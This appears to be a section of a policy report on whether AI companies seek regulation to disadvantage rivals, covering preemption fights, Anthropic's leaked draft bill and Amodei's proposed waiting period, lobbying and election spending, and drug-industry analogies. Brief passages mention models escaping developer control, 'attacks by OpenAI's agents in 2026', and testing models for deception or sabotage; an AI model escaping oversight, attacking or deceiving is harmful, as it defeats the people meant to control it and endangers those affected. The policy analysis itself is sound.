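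### State laws and federal preemption

In the United States, much of the argument has been about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A company that sells nationwide has a legitimate reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty. But preemption weakens regulation if Congress sets a lower standard than the states did, or none at all.

In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that AI companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws. A few months later the Senate considered a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposed. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that ten years was too long given how quickly AI was changing, and that the freeze could leave nobody overseeing the companies. He wanted a national transparency standard. The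 Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the freeze.

OpenAI became more supportive of state AI bills as they became milder. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The next year Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which mainly required disclosure, while OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of the state's. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators to cut it back. Both companies spoke in favor of it and called for a federal law.

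Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, went well beyond disclosure. It proposed letting the government block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe and basing fines on a company's worldwide revenue. Developers would also have to hire independent evaluators and protect their models from theft. Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as its proposal.

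The rules would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare small companies that are not at the frontier, which suggests that the proposal is not meant to crush start-ups. But it would cover OpenAI and Google, and probably Alibaba, whose open-weight models put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Whether it favored Anthropic over these companies would depend on the tests a model had to pass.

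### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It gave the government much less power than readers of the June proposal might have expected. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

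Safety advocates compared the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that Anthropic's version would require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.

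The evaluators were another weak point. They could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examined, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. Both bills would also have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, so under Anthropic's draft only Congress could have tightened the rules later. But Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment.

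Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put the June proposal into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept, and that Anthropic seemed willing to accept too little.

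The draft would have limited the regulator's power, which counts against the view that Anthropic wants a powerful regulator to use against its competitors. Hashim suspects that Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration. That is plausible, because export controls had already forced the company to withdraw its models temporarily. But a company that fears arbitrary decisions could ask for clear standards and a right of appeal without making a dangerous model so hard to block.

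### Amodei's November plan

A month later, in the second part of his essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei proposed a stricter law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, limits on how quickly AI systems can improve themselves, and control over the general pace of development. The government could block risky training as well as risky releases. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

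Anthropic had already begun to follow parts of the plan, such as working with embedded evaluators. A former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that this pattern is a commercial strategy, in which a large company asks for a law that matches what it already does so that only its competitors have to spend more. Amodei gives a different explanation, the "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a safety measure attracts employees and customers, and its competitors then copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them.

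Both explanations predict that Anthropic will adopt a measure first and then ask for a law, so that sequence isn't evidence for one over the other. A better test is whether Anthropic supports rules that would burden it more than its competitors. The waiting period would be such a rule only if competitors had a shorter wait, or none, when they reached the same level.

In *AI leaders beg*, Axios reported in December that David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". She also objected that he wanted the government to apply his own proposed rules to every frontier company.

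The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had welcomed Amodei's September essay. This makes it less likely that they saw his general approach as an attempt to put them at a disadvantage, although they responded before he outlined a law. Sacks could reply that all of these companies are incumbents and would benefit if the rules kept others out. The companies with the most reason to object would then be those just below the frontier, which might grow enough to be covered by the rules within a year or two.

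Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic is also telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. A sincere person with that much at stake can still misjudge what is in the public interest, which is a good reason not to let the company write the law.

### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic and OpenAI are spending much more on federal lobbying than they used to. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, puts Anthropic's spending at $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, nearly triple the earlier figure, and OpenAI's at $2.22 million, nearly double. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone had overtaken the chip maker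 Nvidia by the second quarter.

Lobbying spending kept rising into the autumn. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a spike in the third quarter, as AI companies faced criticism from both parties. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company. That is slightly more than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent in the previous six months.

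Drug companies still spend far more on lobbying. The watchdog OpenSecrets counted roughly $380 million in federal lobbying by makers of drugs and health products in 2023. At their pace in early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would together spend $11.5 million in a year, or about 3% of that. The comparison is rough because it sets two companies against a whole industry and uses different years. The trends also differ. *Healthcare's top lobbying spenders in 2026 so far* (Emerson, 2026) reports that the healthcare industry, which includes drug companies, spent less on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, although the decline was uneven.

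The spending totals don't show whether a company wanted strict rules or weak ones, because federal disclosure forms list the subjects and bills it lobbied on but not its position. Google, Microsoft and Meta also lobby on many subjects besides AI. Anthropic's $3.53 million could have paid for meetings about the power to block models, about preemption, or about its own disputes with the administration.

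### The 2026 elections

Campaign spending reveals more about what donors want, because the main political groups state their aims. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to related groups that don't disclose their donors. That is about thirty times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Campaign Legal Center compares the AI industry with drug and oil companies, but thinks the industry's election strategy follows that of cryptocurrency companies more closely.

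Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

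A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not go to elections. The gift could still free other money for campaigns.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-authored the RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge calculates that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all primaries went to this race, slightly less than the total from Stan's figures.

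OpenAI spoke in favor of the RAISE Act in December, but six months later a group that its president, Brockman, helped fund spent heavily to defeat Bores, who helped write the law. Brockman and his wife gave the money personally, so OpenAI can say that it didn't change its position. State legislators considering a similar bill would probably still notice what happened to Bores.

Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than on any other candidate in the November elections. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Most Republicans whom Leading the Future or its rival network, Public First, backed in the closest races also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, although the candidate it had spent the most on had lost in June.

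White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of them. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures combine two industries, so they don't show how badly the AI groups did alone. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, connects the losses to anger about data centers. The donors' money may have made their candidates easier to attack on that issue.

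The AI groups' spending may have achieved something despite the lost elections. Sledge found shortly before the vote that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of Leading the Future's spending that autumn went to candidates who were almost certain to win. Donors who back such candidates are more likely hoping for goodwill from people who will vote on AI laws than trying to change the result.

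### Two studies of capture

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were in the United States and worked in government, universities, think tanks or advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss. A company might do this by arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race.

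Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said AI developers had not yet earned enough from their products to be thinking about protecting a market. The other said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost $1 billion.

The first of these reasons is out of date, because Anthropic has become profitable and several companies now sell AI on a large scale. The second is still fairly strong for companies that want to train a frontier model from scratch, but weaker for competitors that build on an open-weight model or train their own model on another model's answers.

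The study also has limits that its authors partly acknowledge. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it for expertise and convenience. Leaving out company employees reduced one source of bias but excluded the people most likely to know why a company took a position. The table may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, so the study is better evidence of what experts feared than of what companies had achieved.

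Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, but that count depends heavily on how they chose the articles. The first 25 came from a collection that members of the research team had shared with one another, which deliberately focused on regulation and industry narratives. For the other 75, the researchers searched Google News for periods around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. They kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained words such as "antitrust", "policy" or "OpenAI", narrowed these to 181 and sampled 75. They found capture in all of the first 25 articles and in 64 of the 75 from Reuters.

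A filter that includes "antitrust" will tend to pick up stories about companies accused of breaking the law, which may partly explain why evasion of existing law was one of the most common categories. The study's definition also covers a company that ignores copyright law, even if it hasn't changed any rule. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest, so many of the 249 instances would probably not qualify.

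Neither study is a good test of whether AI companies seek strict rules to hurt rivals. Birhane and colleagues group lobbying for tougher rules with lobbying for weaker ones. The articles they analyzed end in March 2025, before California passed SB 53, Leading the Future began or Amodei called for a slowdown. The interviews took place even earlier.

### Do companies want weak rules or strict ones?

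The experts mainly feared that companies would get weak rules, but under the theory of raising rivals' costs, an incumbent may ask for strict ones.

The conflict mostly disappears when we consider whom a rule covers. Current American laws exempt nearly all small developers, so an incumbent that cared only about profit should try to weaken those laws. Both theories therefore predict lobbying against laws like SB 53. Their predictions differ for rules that also cover rivals, such as a license for every developer or a ban on publishing powerful models.

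| Company or group | Requests for stricter rules | Requests for weaker rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licenses for powerful models (2023) | Lighter duties under the EU's AI Act, relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Government power to block models, embedded evaluators, waiting periods | Narrow blocking power and preemption in the leaked draft |
| Mistral | No clear example | An exemption from duties under the EU's AI Act |
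| Leading the Future | No clear example | Light national rules that override state laws |

The requests from Leading the Future and Mistral closely match what the experts feared, and so do most of OpenAI's. The exception is Altman's testimony. It is the best example of a request that could have shut out rivals, though an imperfect one because he wanted to exempt small developers. His proposal would have become a barrier if Congress had dropped the exemption or set the threshold too low.

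Anthropic's motives are harder to identify. It has supported laws that cost it money and exempt most of its potential challengers, so it is unlikely to be trying to raise rivals' costs. The company says it supports them because the danger is real, and the attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 support the general concern. Anthropic may also gain a reputation for safety that helps it sell to cautious customers, and it might prefer a moderate law now to a harsher one after a disaster. It could have all these motives at once. The leaked draft suggests that its concern for safety competes with a strong wish to limit the government's power over the company.

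### Who gains from the accusation of capture?

Companies that oppose regulation also use the word "capture" in their arguments. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen used Bruce Yandle's term "bootleggers" for AI executives who, he said, wanted regulation to protect them from competition. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation. Meta was publishing open-weight models at the time, and strict rules could have stopped it. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they seem to serve the accuser's interests, and cite both men among their examples.

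By Yandle's reasoning, Andreessen could be a bootlegger too. His firm invests in AI companies that would save money under light regulation, and he later gave $25 million to a group that campaigns for it. The "Baptists" would then be people who sincerely believe that regulation slows useful inventions or gives the government too much control.

Accusations and safety warnings can both be correct even when the people making them stand to gain. Andreessen's claim can be at least partly checked, because a proposal's thresholds show which companies would have to comply. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would apply to almost no AI start-ups. The accusation is more plausible for a rule restricting open-weight models, because such a rule could hurt those start-ups without applying to them directly.

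## How exclusion through rules is detected

A rule's thresholds show which companies it would cover, but not why a company wants it or how much it expects to gain. In the pharmaceutical cases, companies seldom admitted that they meant to delay a competitor, so investigators had to infer motive and expected gain from contracts, internal forecasts, share prices and the dates of petitions. Much less of this evidence is available for AI companies.

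### Settlements that drug companies must file

Under a 2003 law, brand-name and generic companies must send certain agreements to the FTC and the Justice Department. The deadline is ten days after signing, according to the FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission* (2006). The agencies can therefore read a patent settlement years before buyers find out whether it cost them anything.

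The filings quickly revealed that settlements paying the generic company had reappeared in fiscal 2005, for the first time since 1999 according to the FTC. The FTC's *Agreements Filed with the Federal Trade Commission* for fiscal 2021 gives the later counts.

| Fiscal year | All final settlements | With payment and delayed entry | The same, leaving out those that paid only legal fees below $7 million |
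|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2005 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2015 | 170 | 14 | 5 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

The last column is a better guide than the third to what *Actavis* changed. The third column's figure for 2021 is almost back to its old level, but all 33 payments that year were for legal fees, and they averaged about $3.1 million. Under the ruling, a large unexplained payment is a sign of a weak patent, but a payment of this size usually has an innocent explanation.

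Even that column misses some rewards. In fiscal 2021, 17 settlements had terms that FTC staff could classify only as "possible compensation". Two had a declining royalty like the one in the Amitiza case. Eleven limited how much the generic company could sell, which can keep the price high for both companies. MLex's *Quantity restrictions increasingly prevalent in pharma patent settlements, US FTC finds* (2025) reports that such limits became more common between 2018 and 2021. Staff would have to study each drug's market to know whether a limit amounted to a payment, and the annual summary doesn't include that analysis.

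The public also learns about the filings late. According to JD Supra, the FTC published its summaries for fiscal 2018 to 2021 together in January 2025. By then, a settlement from October 2017 was more than seven years old.

### Compulsory questions and internal documents

The FTC can't tell from a contract alone what the companies thought it was worth. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions and hand over records for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC used this power for its 2002 study of generic drugs, which recommended the filing requirement that Congress passed a year later.

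The FTC used the same power to study authorized generics, which are brand-name companies' own generic versions of their drugs. In 2011 it reported that competition from an authorized generic cut the first challenger's revenue by 40% to 52% on average during its 180 days of protection. If a challenger expected to earn $100 million in that period as the only generic seller, a promise not to launch an authorized generic would be worth $40 million to $52 million, even if the settlement didn't mention any amount.

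These studies are slow, and the FTC has to keep much of what it learns confidential. To punish anyone, the agency would have to bring a separate case.

In a lawsuit, the other side can obtain a company's emails and forecasts, and the forecasts tend to be more useful. If the company's planners expected a generic in 2018 without a settlement and in 2021 with one, a jury has a direct estimate of the delay. An email about crushing a competitor is more memorable but weaker evidence, since companies that compete fairly also write such emails.

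Plaintiffs who lose early, like the buyers in the Bystolic case, may never see these files. Legal advice normally stays confidential even from plaintiffs who do see them.

### What share prices can show

Investors often estimate what a deal is worth within minutes, and their estimate is public. Economists compare the change in a company's share price with the change they would have expected from the market that day:

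abnormal return = actual change − expected change

Suppose a company's shares rise 6% on the day it announces a settlement. The market rises 1%, and the company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. The expected rise is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 4.8%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is $2.4 billion, far more than it could have saved in legal fees.

Drake, Starr and McGuire used this approach in their 2014 study, with a comparison group of settlements that had no apparent payment. The method is less informative when investors already expected the news or when the company announced something else on the same day. It also can't distinguish a gain at customers' expense from one that customers share. And it can't be used for a company whose shares don't trade publicly, which was true of Anthropic until recently.

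### Petitions that arrive just before the generic

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to act on a drug, for example by requiring more tests before it approves a generic. The agency set up the process in the 1970s to let ordinary people take part in its decisions. Supporters hoped such procedures would make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator.

Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, studied how drug companies used petitions to the FDA. They collected the petitions filed from 2000 to 2012, picked out those that could delay a generic, and matched them with generic applications that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2015. Of all the petitions filed, including those about food, tobacco and medical devices, nearly 15% could have delayed a generic. Companies most often filed these within six months of the generic's approval.

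The FDA rarely grants these petitions. Carrier (2018), in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, reports that the agency denied 92% of the petitions about pending generics that it received from 2011 to 2015. It denied 98% of those filed within six months of the date a patent or other legal protection expired. Bayer filed one about Mirena, a contraceptive device, a day before the patent expired.

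A safety objection to a generic is suspicious when a company raises it around the date its patent expires, because a safety problem has no connection with that date. A company that was honestly worried would have good reason to speak up as soon as it knew. But delaying the generic becomes valuable to the company only around the date of expiry, because the patent keeps the generic out until then.

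The denials add to the suspicion that companies file petitions to delay generics. A company that only wanted the FDA to agree would have little reason to keep paying for requests that fail 98% of the time. But if a petition costs $500,000 and the company earns an extra $1 million for each day without a generic, half a day's delay covers the cost, even if the FDA is certain to reject the petition.

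Neither clue is conclusive. A brand-name company may file late because it learned late how a particular generic works, and the FDA can deny a petition that raised a reasonable question. Feldman and colleagues' timing result may also reflect the FDA's deadlines. The agency generally had to answer these petitions within 180 days, later 150, and Carrier describes cases in which it denied the petition and approved the generic on the same day. Any petition handled this way would have been filed within about six months of approval, whatever the company's motive. Carrier's figure for petitions filed near a patent's expiry is better evidence, because a petition cannot change the expiry date.

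The delay the petitions caused is harder to measure. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, but Carrier points out that the agency did not count a delay if it answered the petition on time. A generic that was ready in January but waited until May for the answer would not appear in the total. Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites an estimate that four baseless petitions cost society $1.9 billion. The researchers chose those four because they looked abusive, so the average petition probably cost much less.

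The FDA can reject petitions filed mainly for delay, but according to Carrier, it had never used this power by 2018, because it must also find that the petition raises no valid issue on its face. A company can avoid that finding by hiring a scientist to write a detailed petition. An AI regulator with a similar power might find it just as hard to use, so a firm deadline that doesn't depend on motive would probably work better.

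### Carpenter and Moss's test for capture

A 92% denial rate suggests that drug companies were abusing the process, but also that they had not captured the FDA, at least on these questions. The agency was slow, however, and companies can use a slow regulator to exclude a competitor even when the regulator rejects their requests.

Daniel Carpenter, who built the model of drug approval described earlier, and David Moss of Harvard Business School thought that people alleged capture too easily. In their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, they asked anyone who makes the accusation to do three things:

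- define the public interest in a way that others could challenge
- show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, a rule still does more good than harm, but less good than it could. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the rule. They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens the rules that bind it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this for AI.

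The first requirement is hard to meet for AI. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm and someone who cares mainly about innovation could disagree about whether the same law shows capture.

The second requirement rules out many current accusations, because a bill that Congress hasn't passed hasn't changed policy and can be at most an attempt at capture. The third requires evidence of intent, which filings and internal documents could help provide.

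### What the government can see of AI companies

The FTC has already used section 6(b) on the AI industry. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a year later its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In return for their investments, the cloud companies received rights such as a share of revenue and some control or exclusivity. The AI developers had to spend much of the money on their partners' computing services. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for the developers in them to switch suppliers and for other developers to get computing power.

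Outsiders would probably not have learned most of this without compulsory orders. But the study covered developers' dealings with investors and suppliers, not with one another, and it ended before the talks about slowing down began. The FTC could send new orders asking what the developers have told each other about the pace of development, and how each expects a slowdown to affect its market share. The companies would probably object that the Constitution protects their private discussions about lobbying, so the questions about market share might be easier to enforce.

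Lobbying disclosures reveal less. Anthropic's forms didn't show how hard its draft bill would make it to block a dangerous model, and the public found out only because someone leaked the draft.

The government has also started looking for rules that harm competition. The Justice Department created a task force on anticompetitive regulations in March 2025. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify their own rules that create monopolies or keep out new companies, and the FTC asked the public for examples. The Justice Department extended the search to state laws in August.

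These reviews could help a start-up that faces an unnecessary licensing rule but can't afford to sue. They are less suited to proposed AI rules because they mostly examine existing ones. They also depend on who complains. A large company can call a rule anticompetitive simply because it is expensive to follow, and the agencies that judge competition may know little about the danger the rule addresses.

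### Do AI developers have to file their agreements?

No American law appears to require AI developers to report their agreements with one another to the government. The 2003 law applies to drug companies. The state frontier laws that AEI reviewed deal with safety disclosures and don't obviously cover pacts between developers. Companies must notify the government of large mergers, but an agreement to slow down isn't a merger. Reporting a joint research venture is voluntary. In 2004, the EU abolished its system for notifying agreements between companies.

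Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it now generally has to disclose important contracts outside its ordinary business. But an informal understanding about release dates might not count as a contract, and the companies could argue that a safety agreement involving no money wasn't important to investors.

Some people outside the industry want such an agreement. A September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Verification would show whether the companies kept their promises, but an antitrust agency might still not learn what they had promised, or whether they had also discussed prices or customers.

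A filing rule like the one for drug settlements would be an inexpensive way to fill this gap. In the *Buist* case, the plaintiffs don't know whether the companies' joint work concerned tests or release dates. If the companies had to file any agreement about training or releases within ten days, the FTC could read it and find out. Some details would have to stay secret for security, and companies determined to collude could avoid putting anything in writing. But companies that wanted to cooperate honestly would have a record of how far their cooperation went.

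### The waiting period: who would bear the cost?

Amodei's proposed waiting period is a useful test of these methods because it is specific and his company could plausibly gain from it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would bar a developer for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

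The restriction concerns research, so a company could presumably still sell the model while it waited. The wait would somewhat slow work on the next model at companies that train frontier models and use them for research, including Anthropic.

Whether the required wait burdens the leader or a challenger more depends on what a model must be "greater" than for the law to apply. Suppose the wait is 75 days and a challenger is 90 days behind the leader. The leader finishes a model on day 0 and can use it for research from day 75. The challenger finishes an equally good model on day 90. If the law covers only models that exceed the best in the industry, the challenger can use its model immediately, and the gap shrinks from 90 days to 15. If the law covers any model that exceeds the same company's previous one, the challenger has to wait until day 165, and the gap remains 90 days.

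Under the second version, a newcomer could be worse off than an established company, because it would have to improve its models in large steps to catch up and might have to wait after each one. Amodei's outline leaves open which version would apply. The wording of Anthropic's own, shorter commitment points toward the version that burdens the leader. The company will wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

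This difference matters because the leading companies are close together. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A wait of two or three months could therefore remove most of a leader's advantage or preserve all of it.

### Who would be exempt?

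David Sacks objected that Amodei's plan creates "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This is a reasonable objection to requiring audits or embedded evaluators for every model. It doesn't fit the waiting period well, because a company that adapts a small model to answer customer emails isn't using a much stronger frontier model to build the next one.

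VandeHei and Allen respond that small downloadable models can be dangerous too. But if Congress extended the whole plan to small models for that reason, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

In the wording that Lifland quotes, Amodei gives no threshold for the waiting period. Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold for its June framework, but the framework came out before the waiting period, and its threshold may not apply. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and meet the revenue or research-spending condition described earlier.

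The financial condition provides most of the protection for start-ups, because at the rough prices used earlier for the American thresholds, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Sacks made a similar point in October about Anthropic's draft bill, which he predicted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He also said that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A waiting period with both conditions would come close to what he described.

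An American law could not easily control Chinese developers' research, so they could keep working during the waiting period. That makes the waiting period a poor tool for protecting American incumbents. Export controls, which Amodei also supports, would offset some of the incumbents' disadvantage.

### Who asked for it, and why?

The chief executive of a leading company proposed the rule, which is a reason for suspicion, but people without an obvious commercial interest had suggested similar rules before. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had written about waiting periods, and it supports this one but wants it to be longer. Whatever Anthropic's motives are, some of the rule's supporters are what Yandle calls Baptists, people who sincerely support a regulation for moral reasons.

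The other leading companies didn't all ask for the same thing. VandeHei and Allen report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how capable AI can become, and want developers to prove their safeguards work before each new level. Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea of a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Their statements support regulation in general but are weak evidence of a joint plan to obtain this particular rule.

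Amodei's other requests count somewhat against a purely selfish explanation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing broad preemption of state laws and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company looking mainly for legal protection would want both. But the draft Anthropic circulated weeks earlier would have overridden state frontier laws, so it is too early to know which position the company will defend in negotiations.

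The proposal also doesn't fit the strategy of asking for a law that matches what a company already does. A 60-to-90-day law would burden Anthropic too, by making it wait 46 to 76 days longer than the 14 days it now plans.

The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day Amodei published the plan doesn't settle the question of motive, and it is close to useless as evidence of exclusion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading, which implies that they had closed at about $91.50 the day before. Investors may have expected the rules to protect the company, but the rise may also have had other causes. The shares had dipped below $83 the previous week, so they had already risen by more than 10% in the few days before the plan came out. In the same essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at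 least six weeks.

### Would the wait make AI safer?

The waiting period is supposed to slow the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, but the available estimates suggest the effect would be modest. Lifland projects a delay of about two months in the full automation of AI research and about three and a half to five months in the automation of nearly all office work. These are medians from a wide range, and Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

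A 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by an estimated 126 days (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The delay is longer than 60 days because the wait applies again to each new model. If superintelligence took six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, and all research stopped during each wait, the delay would be 360 days. The estimate is lower because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

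Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Both estimates are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. A small safety benefit leaves less to weigh against any harm a rule does to competition, but it doesn't make the rule anticompetitive.

Much of the benefit would depend on what companies did during the wait. If evaluators used the 60 days to test a model for deception or sabotage before it helped design its successor, they could prevent a serious mistake, even if the wait barely changed the date of superintelligence. Without suitable tests, the wait might achieve little.

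### Is there a less exclusionary rule?

Lifland would rather limit how much computing power each company can use for AI research, which could be easier on challengers. If the cap were 100,000 chips, a company using 300,000 would have to cut back, while one using 50,000 could double its use. But the cap would restrict all of a large company's research, including work that poses no danger, so it is narrower only in whom it affects.

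Congress could make the waiting period less likely to exclude newcomers by covering only models that exceed the best in the industry and by keeping the financial threshold. It could also require that any extension of the wait apply to every company. A fixed wait requires little judgment from officials, which helps newcomers the agency doesn't know. Carpenter's model of drug approval suggests that if officials could set a different wait for each company, familiar companies might get shorter ones.

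OpenAI's alternative would carry a greater risk of excluding new companies. If developers had to prove their safeguards before going further, someone would have to decide what counted as proof. An established company could afford more tests and would have more experience with the people judging them. Such a rule might still be safer than a fixed wait, because a dangerous model would not become usable just because 60 days had passed.

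### Applying the capture test

The waiting period isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because no legislature has adopted it. If Congress passed the version that covers only models better than the current best, a charge of capture would be hard to sustain, since the rule would restrict the leader most. The version that compares each model with the same company's previous one deserves more suspicion, especially if a large developer had lobbied for that wording after seeing forecasts that the rule would preserve the developer's lead.

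Nobody outside the companies can currently check for such forecasts. There is also no public record of what the developers have said to each other about the wait, and the estimates of its effects on safety come from a single model of AI progress. Anthropic's 14-day experiment could supply some of the missing evidence if the company published what its evaluators found during each wait and how much research it had to postpone. Outsiders could then compare the two before Congress decided whether a 60-day wait was worth the delay to research.
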